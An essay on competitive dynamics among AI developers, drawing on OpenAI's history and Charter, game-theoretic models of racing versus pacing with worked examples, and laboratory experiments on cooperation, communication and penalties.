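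People who share the goal of "safe and beneficial AI" can still easily mistrust each other, because the goal covers several dangers without ranking them. Someone who mainly fears an accident will want the most careful developer to finish first, and most developers probably consider themselves careful. To someone who most fears a single company monopolizing powerful AI, it seems important for a challenger to catch up with the leader. Someone more afraid of an authoritarian government winning may see a slowdown in democratic countries as the greater risk.

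The remedies also conflict. Giving everyone access to powerful AI reduces the danger of monopoly but makes misuse easier. Each additional developer also increases the chance that someone will misjudge a dangerous system.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders worried about who would build advanced AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In February 2016, a few months after the founding, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to The Decoder.

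The founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, described OpenAI as a non-profit that could focus on benefiting humanity because it did not need to make money. Brockman hoped OpenAI would be a neutral group and shift the discussion toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

By 2017 the founders were making the same argument against each other that they had made against Google. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes a power struggle in which Musk wanted to be chief executive, and Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, objected that he could end up with absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a message quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives*, they reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which all three feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis,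 might create. They thought it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become the dictator instead. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement.

These emails became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog, so they are a selection, and some of the stated fears may have covered a wish for money or control. But the two motives are hard to separate, because a person who wants to lead also has an incentive to believe that they would be the safest leader.

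### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a possible remedy for a race between well-meaning developers. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believes advocacy alone would give it too little influence.

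The promise's weakness is that it depends on OpenAI's opinion of its rival. In the example of A and B, suppose A steps aside so that B can take its time. A still puts the risk of disaster at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent if both rush, so it would rather race. It would step aside only if it thought B was less than 10 percentage points more dangerous than itself. The promise also applies only when a rival is ahead, and if several companies are roughly level, each can believe that no rival is ahead.

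In 2019 OpenAI said it needed to invest billions of dollars, much of it in computing power, and set up a company whose investors could earn a limited return. Microsoft was about to invest. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the Charter's promise at the top. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that it gave Microsoft the power to block any merger. This account comes from a *New Yorker* investigation that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to Tech Brew, the investigation draws on Amodei's own notes, so the account may be one-sided.

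Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly because of a dispute over the Charter's promise to reduce competition near the end of the race. They founded Anthropic, which increased competition by becoming one of OpenAI's main rivals.

OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success, according to the *New Yorker* passage in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. In November 2023, the board fired Altman, whom members accused of misrepresenting facts and deceiving them about safety procedures. It then approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to a person with direct knowledge cited in Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*.

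No merger followed. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. OpenAI had been about to close an investment that valued it at $86 billion, according to the *New Yorker* text on Readwise. The board had the formal authority to act on its view of OpenAI's mission, but it hadn't persuaded the investors and employees the company also needed.

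Musk later sued to hold OpenAI to its founding mission of benefiting humanity, which he accused the company, Altman and Brockman of abandoning. The Decoder (2026) valued the lawsuit at $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come with no conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, the rival its founders had wanted to counter.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

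The promise to stop competing is still in OpenAI's Charter. When OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) lists using those principles among the commitments that Delaware's attorney general secured. Critics of the change welcome this in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but argue that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

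In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, Altman (2026) doesn't mention stepping aside for a rival. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, but the new principles don't repeal the Charter, where OpenAI promised to do so. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to that promise and to explain how it is preparing to keep it.

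### The race to the top

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say they want AI to be safe and to benefit humanity, but they emphasise different dangers. The first of Altman's 2026 principles is to resist the concentration of power, and he wants to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He also argues that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. These concerns give both companies a reason to stay near the front. OpenAI would do so to spread the technology, and Anthropic to give a careful developer influence over how others build it.

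Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his "race to the top" strategy means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. It doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Good practices also attract good employees. When recruits accept a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

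This is a plausible way to spread practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. But Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it. The method also seems poorly suited to slowing AI down. A company can copy a safety test and keep its place in the race, but if it slows down to match a rival, it may fall behind unless the others slow down too.

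Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The strategy reduces total risk only if Anthropic's safety practices spread enough to make up for the extra speed, which is difficult to measure.

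Any developer that trusts its own judgement can make the same argument for being in front. If it is wrong about how careful it is, it may be the overoptimistic actor that Bostrom and colleagues warn about, and it would have trouble noticing its own mistake. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI down, the first of which was to bring outside evaluators into AI companies to check their safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, but the other two require companies and governments to act together.

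## When would self-interested developers slow down without an enforcer?

Some of Amodei's competitors say they would like to slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would call for a pause, provided that all his rivals were sure to join it, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

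Companies could slow down without an enforcer if each earned more by slowing down as long as the others did too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is true of two firms that care only about profit.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's AI is ahead of safety. Once the more capable AI pulls ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may rise as the gap widens. Even after a pause, the danger remains until safety catches up with the more capable AI.

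The model describes the firms' incentives with three rates. A racing firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α (alpha), and a racing rival lowers them at rate β (beta). The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The discount rate r measures impatience, or how quickly a profit loses value to the firm as the wait for it grows.

The danger is also a rate. A hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster in the next year, if none has happened yet. Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give permanent racing, from a starting point level with safety, the same value as the changing hazard does.

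If both firms pace, they advance at speed g, in step with safety, and run no risk.

### When does pacing pay?

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g. Each firm's own extra progress adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth and its rival's subtracts (1 − g)β, for a net change of (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this figure, the firms gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger. They then can't sustain permanent pacing, because either could race and be sure of earning more, whatever the other did.

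A firm that slows down alone gives up more than this, because it loses the whole (1 − g)α from its own extra progress while its rival advances as fast as before. In a middle range of hazards, therefore, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither wants to slow down if its rival will race regardless. Once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, avoiding it is worth that loss to a firm in the lead, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

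| Effective hazard | What is stable |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range, the firms are in an assurance game. The range has width (1 − g)β, and it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β is almost as large as α, the firms give up almost nothing by slowing down together, since most of what each gains by racing is taken from the other. But a firm that slows down alone still loses just as much, so fierce rivals can have a great deal to gain from an agreement and still get stuck in a race.

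In the lowest range, the game is Deadlock because both firms prefer racing. Everyone else might strongly disagree, but they have no influence on the outcome in this model.

### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. These rates have no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a racing firm's own progress raises its profits by about 20 percent a year, a racing rival lowers them by 10 percent, and the hazard is about 9 percent a year. The firms are rather impatient, discounting the future by 30 percent a year.

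The lower threshold is 1/2 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the upper one is 1/2 × 2 = 1, so a hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 and the firms discount them at 3, so the profit stream is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 for each unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard raises the effective discount rate to 3.9, so the stream is worth 1/(3.9 − 1) = 0.345. If one unit of time is ten years, pacing is worth four years of current profits and racing about three and a half.

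Yet a firm whose rival always races does better by racing too. Suppose one firm is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If it paces, the rival takes 0.2 units of time to catch up, and nobody is in danger until then. But the rival keeps racing, so the danger begins anyway, and the firm goes back to racing without its lead. Pacing first is worth 0.3396 to the firm, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximising firm will still race.

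A firm without a lead has even less reason to slow down. The danger depends on whichever firm's AI is more capable, so a firm that slows down while an equally advanced rival keeps going loses profits without making anyone safer.

When safety research is faster, firms give up less speed by pacing. If g were 3/4 and the hazard stayed at 0.9, the thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would no longer be stable. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and so does patience when the danger grows during a race. But if the hazard rises slowly enough with the gap between capabilities and safety, racing remains stable even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

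### The threat to race

Two firms in the middle range can keep each other pacing with a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and if either speeds up, both race forever. When capabilities are public, a firm that speeds up causes its rival to race immediately, so it gives up a future worth 0.400 for one worth 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper threshold, permanent pacing is sustainable if and only if each firm values it at least as highly as mutual racing.

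A threat works only if the other side believes it. The threat to race forever is believable because, in the middle range, racing is a firm's best response to a rival that will do the same. This threat sustains the agreement without a regulator, but the penalty the firms would impose on each other also puts everybody else at risk. If a firm mistook an ordinary product launch for a breakaway, the agreement would end in a permanent race.

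Above the upper threshold, the threat no longer works, because a firm that got ahead would want to slow down for its own sake. The other firm also no longer needs the threat, because it can pause and let its rival take the lead, knowing that the rival doesn't want a disaster either.

All this assumes that the firms start in time. If their AI is already ahead of safety, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, two firms level with each other would wait if catching up took no more than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months on the ten-year reading. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing, though the same firms, just as worried about disaster, would have paced if they had begun early.

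### Hidden models

AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a time L, and earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret for that long. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because both are now moving at top speed.

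In the middle range, pacing is stable only if L is no longer than some maximum, L*. The formula for L* requires the hazard to have a ceiling below the upper threshold, so this example uses a constant hazard of 0.9. Breaking away is then worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and its value approaches 0.417 if the rival never notices. Pacing is worth 0.400, so breaking away becomes the better choice once L exceeds about 0.61. If one unit of time is ten years, that is about six years. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, it would be about seven months.

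L* also falls steeply when the danger is smaller. At a hazard of 0.6, both firms still do better by pacing than by racing, but L* is only 0.09, or less than 11 months on the slow reading and about one month on the fast one.

If models stay hidden for longer than L*, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, so secrecy can keep them from cooperating even when their interests would otherwise allow it. They may therefore benefit from showing each other their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators embedded in the companies.

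When the effective hazard reaches the upper threshold, pacing is stable no matter how long models stay hidden. But secrecy also makes mutual racing stable at every level of danger, at least by the weaker test that Fudenberg and Koh apply to hidden models. Under that test, racing is stable as long as no firm would depart from its plan at the outset.

The firms in this model have a fixed top speed, so L* doesn't change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret restart gets faster the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than six if it restarted after two years. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret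 restart takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a long pause needs cheap monitoring or some limit on the growth of computing power.

### Does it help to know more about a rival?

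A firm may also doubt that its rival would slow down, whatever the rival learned. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm might be a type that never stops. Unlike in their later model, stopping is permanent, so a firm that stops can't threaten to start again. If trust between the firms is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Faster detection of a rival's stop does not always help. In one example, racing on is so dangerous that a future in which both firms stop is worth more than eight times as much as one in which both race. Suppose that each firm sees just over an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop:

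- If news of a stop takes 2.5 units of time to arrive on average, both firms stopping at once is stable, though so is racing.
- If it takes one unit, each firm would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop. Since both wait, neither stops.
- If it takes half a unit, a willing rival responds so quickly that stopping first becomes a better bet than racing forever.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse if it lets firms wait for proof without making it safe to slow down first. This matters less if a firm that slows down first can resume development when others don't follow.

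Knowing how capable a rival is raises a separate problem. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, the model in which races are safest when teams don't know who is ahead. It adds luck to the race, using a parameter m, called decisiveness, to measure how reliably a small advantage brings victory. At m = 6, for example, a state with a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65 percent of the time.

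In this model, when capabilities are public knowledge, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who discover that they are close cut corners on safety. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6.

False beliefs can also prolong a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles his country had, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

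The case for secrecy in Emery-Xu and colleagues depends on each state choosing its level of safety once and being unable to respond to what the other does. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond, and to do so they mainly need to know whether a rival has sped up. An inspector might be able to confirm that a company is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its models are. This would support the threat of a response without helping a close rival judge when to cut corners.

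### More firms and different estimates of the danger

Two firms can keep AI from advancing faster than safety only if nobody else overtakes them. Fudenberg and Koh leave out new entrants, but their reasoning implies that once a third firm that always races has caught up, the other two can no longer reduce the danger by holding back, and they lose profits by trying. An agreement between today's leaders would therefore have to include any company that could soon catch up, or something would have to prevent that company from doing so.

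Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

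In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but that adding more makes the players less reckless. In the model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable, so the recklessness of the least careful company may matter as much as the number of companies.

Theorists also disagree about what one careful company can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and all of them may end up better off. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one lab's restraint doesn't slow the race, because the others gain as much from speeding up as they did before. In Gan's model, three labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all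 follow a common rule. Whether one company's caution slows its rivals depends on whether it makes speed less valuable to them. That probably varies with the size of the prize for coming first and how much of it a slower company can still win, and neither model settles this for the real industry.

Even two firms may disagree about the danger. In the worked example, suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The second estimate is below the lower threshold of 0.5, so that firm races, and its rival can't deter it by threatening to race too. Pacing lasts only if both firms put the hazard above that threshold. The model also assumes that both firms know the exact level of safety, which no AI company does.

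Convincing everyone that AI is more dangerous would help in this model, but it can backfire in others. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that remains forever after the firms stop. A firm then compares the percentage gain in profits from further progress with the added hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. Suppose that a unit of progress raises profits by 10 percent and adds 0.05 to the hazard, and that the discount rate is 0.1. At an existing hazard of 0.1, the loss is 0.05/0.2, or 25 percent, so the firm stops. At an existing hazard of 0.9, the loss is only 5 percent, so the firm carries on, because it already expects too little future for the added hazard to matter much.

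*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and the losers share any catastrophe. A greater risk widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy AI they expect to do them more harm than good. Warnings about catastrophe seem most useful when slowing down removes the danger and a company that slows down can still make money.

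### Harm beyond lost profits

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that if the firms also took account of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both always race.

Suppose the hazard is constant and each firm weighs harm to other people as heavily as the loss of the profits it could have earned by pacing. A disaster is then twice as bad from the firm's point of view, so the lower threshold halves. In the worked example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. At a hazard of 0.3, these firms could therefore sustain pacing where purely selfish ones would race.

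Even a small concern for other people could greatly lower the threshold, the level of danger at which pacing is in a firm's interest. If a catastrophe did a thousand times as much harm to other people as to the firm, a care weight w of one-thousandth would be enough to halve the threshold. The shared goal of avoiding catastrophe could therefore make a large difference, even among companies that mostly pursue profit.

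It can't rescue a firm that is level with a rival determined to race, because slowing down wouldn't make a disaster any less likely.

Companies that took full account of the danger would still want to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan separates the contest for commercial leadership from each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for others. Together they account for the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and following a common rule. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference on average, and removing only the contest would close over 90 percent of it. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent and neglect of the danger to others accounts for the rest. On these figures, greater concern for others would help most, relative to removing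 the contest, when AI is less dangerous.

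## What do experiments show about promises with and without penalties?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each hold to a slower pace because the other threatens to race forever if it speeds up. People who face similar choices in a laboratory tend to use milder methods, such as talking, promising to hold back and scolding whoever breaks a promise. If the rules allow it, they also pay to fine that person. Researchers can add or remove these options one at a time in an experiment, which nobody can do with AI companies.

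### Covenants and swords

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only penalise each other, and groups that could do both. Each group shared a resource like a fishery, where one person's catch leaves less for the rest.

In every round, participants divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared pool, which paid less as the group put more into it. Each person did best by putting more into the pool than was good for the group. According to standard game theory, talking should have changed nothing, because no one had to keep their promises. The power to fine shouldn't have mattered either, because the person imposing a fine paid its whole cost while everyone shared the benefit.

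Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, brings together the results of this research, including experiments in which groups could choose their own penalties. These are the averages when each participant had 25 tokens a round:

| What the group could do | Share of the maximum return | Rate of defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | No agreement to break |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
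| Fine each other without talking | 39%, before the cost of fines | No agreement to break |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines | Not given |
| Choose their own fines, and did (4 groups) | 93% | 4% |
| Choose their own fines, but did not (2 groups) | 56% | 42% |

The participants who could talk before every round left their computers, sat facing each other and agreed how much everyone should invest. They then chose in private and afterwards learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They complained anyway ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough to get the cheat to keep to the agreement again.

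Talking worked less well when participants had more to gain by cheating. In a version with 10 tokens each, participants who could talk earned close to 100 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements 5 percent of the time. With 25 tokens each, they earned 62 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements 13 percent of the time.

Fines without discussion achieved very little, and their cost wiped out the whole gain. Participants paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else. They mostly fined people who had invested too much, but a few of those fined seem to have taken revenge on people they suspected of fining them. When groups held a single discussion beforehand, fines worked much better, and the return after costs rose to 69 percent. Groups that talked before every round but had no fines earned only 7 points less, though their results varied considerably.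 Those groups met many times, however, so the power to fine may have partly replaced the extra meetings.

Groups that set their own penalties got the best results. The researchers called back experienced participants and let each group decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much everyone should invest. Six groups are too few to tell whether people respect penalties because they chose them, or whether groups that can agree on fines consist of people who would have cooperated anyway.

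*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking again did more than penalties in a later experiment that Ostrom helped run. Participants moved avatars around a computer screen to collect tokens from a shared supply.

### Does it matter how people talk?

Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) pooled the results of many earlier experiments and found that communication increased cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 percent of those who could not. Talking face to face increased cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, but written messages increased it by only 0.46.

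If this holds outside the laboratory, AI companies should get more from meetings than from open letters. *Pacing the Frontier* is a written message, and most of the employees who signed it can't decide how fast their companies go. A meeting of chief executives would be closer to what Ostrom studied. Ostrom thinks people use such discussions to work out the best joint plan and then make promises to those who seem trustworthy. They may also start to ask what "we" should do, as theorists of team reasoning would expect.

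### How cooperation declines

Ostrom's groups often kept their agreements for many rounds. Groups that can neither talk nor punish usually start out fairly cooperative, then cooperate less over time. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) studied this decline and what stops it, using 112 students in groups of four.

Each student received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or contribute them to a project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the group's four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but earned the group a net 0.6, which made the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Each student earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

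Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce anyone's earnings from that round. The first 10 percent reduction cost the punisher one token, and further reductions cost progressively more. Some students stayed in the same group, while others joined a new group of strangers every round. On average, they contributed the following number of tokens out of 20:

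| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same group | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 53 percent of students in fixed groups contributed nothing when they couldn't punish each other, while 82.5 percent contributed everything when they could. When punishment was introduced halfway through a session, contributions jumped immediately, before anyone had used it. The students evidently expected others to punish low contributors, and others did pay to punish them, even when they knew they would never meet again.

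In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 percent less than groups that could not. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, but groups of strangers did so only from the ninth. By the last round, groups that could punish earned about 20 percent more if they were fixed and 10 percent more if they were made up of strangers.

Fehr and Gächter explain the results by supposing that some people are selfish and others will cooperate if the rest do. Without punishment, a cooperative person can respond to a selfish one only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperators and leads them to contribute less too. An AI company has the same problem if it can respond to a rival's racing only by racing as well. Fehr and Gächter cite a model in which a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating. When players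 can punish each other, even a fair-minded minority can bring about full cooperation.

Fehr and Gächter ran two additional sessions to test whether the students had contributed more because others could see what they were doing. In these sessions, students saw everyone's individual contributions but couldn't punish anybody. Contributions were no higher than when students saw only the group's total. This is a small test, but it suggests that verification without enforcement achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma.

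### Would people choose to live with penalties?

Fehr and Gächter decided whether their students could punish each other. In each of 30 rounds of a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach instead let participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without. The 84 participants were divided into seven populations of 12. Both groups ran a similar project, but members of the group with sanctions could also spend a token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one.

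At first, only 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than those in the group without sanctions. By the last round, 93 percent were in the group with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20 and earned 51.4, while the few people left in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication. The results were weaker in Oxford and Warsaw. In Oxford, 64 percent chose sanctions in the last round, and people with sanctions did not earn significantly more than people without them in either city. But the general pattern was the same everywhere, even where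 most people chose sanctions from the start. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against extending the results to other cultures or to cheaper or more expensive sanctions.

These participants learned from experience that they did better under penalties. They had 30 rounds to learn this and could see how both groups were doing. AI companies might likewise come to prefer binding rules after seeing competitors prosper under them.

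In the experiment, people who stayed in the group without sanctions contributed little to their own project, but only their group bore the consequences. An AI company that stays out of an agreement, however, could cause a disaster that also harms the companies inside it, so those companies can't simply wait for the others to join.

Enforcement also does little if people promise little. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* describes a 2026 experiment in which people decided how much money to entrust to others, who declared how much they would return. Making the declarations binding did not significantly increase the amounts entrusted. Binding declarations did help when the recipients had to compete to be chosen, because competition led them to promise more. A law that made AI companies keep their voluntary commitments could have a similar limitation, since a company that expects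 enforcement can promise less.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In all of these experiments, people lost a little when others cheated a little. A catastrophe is different because it may not happen until some limit is crossed. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of danger in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Participants in groups of ten first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They then decided how much to contribute. If the total was below a threshold, everyone lost a large sum.

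When participants knew the threshold, most groups avoided the catastrophe. Not knowing exactly how much they would lose made little difference. But when they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten companies 30 units, and they know they can prevent it by giving up a total of 150 units of profit for safety. If nine companies give up 15 each, the tenth can save 1 unit by giving up only 14, but it would then cause a disaster that costs it 30. No company wants to cheat as long as the others do their part, so this is an assurance game.

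Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. If the total is in this range, a company that gives up one unit less raises the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. It saves 1 unit and expects to lose only 0.3, because nine-tenths of the total expected loss of 3 units falls on the other nine companies. Every company therefore has a reason to give up less, and the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

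Either better knowledge or care for the other companies can resolve this dilemma without penalties. If research narrowed the range to between 140 and 160, giving up one unit less would raise the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. A company would then expect to lose 1.5 units by saving 1, so restraint would be stable again. If the range stays wide, a company that gives up one more unit saves itself 0.3 units and the other nine companies 2.7 in total. It will give up that unit if it cares enough about the others to give each one's losses a weight w of at least 0.26 relative to its own.

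Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic, or how much safety work would be enough. A company can therefore assume that training one more powerful model probably won't cause a catastrophe, and it will probably be right. If every company reasons this way, the combined risk may be large. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that a shared goal such as "avoid catastrophe" would be much more effective if companies could agree on a measurable danger point. Even a somewhat arbitrary agreed limit could help, but only if companies faced consequences for crossing it, because the real danger would still rise gradually on both sides of the limit.

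The companies in the example decide only once. If they could watch each other and respond, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, they would lose more by cheating.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Few experiments have dealt with AI races directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies in two-player races. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

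A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. People chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, and the measure of risk attitudes did not predict their choices.

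The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest involved the rival's last move. If the two players were level and a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This held in every version of the analysis that included the rival's last move.

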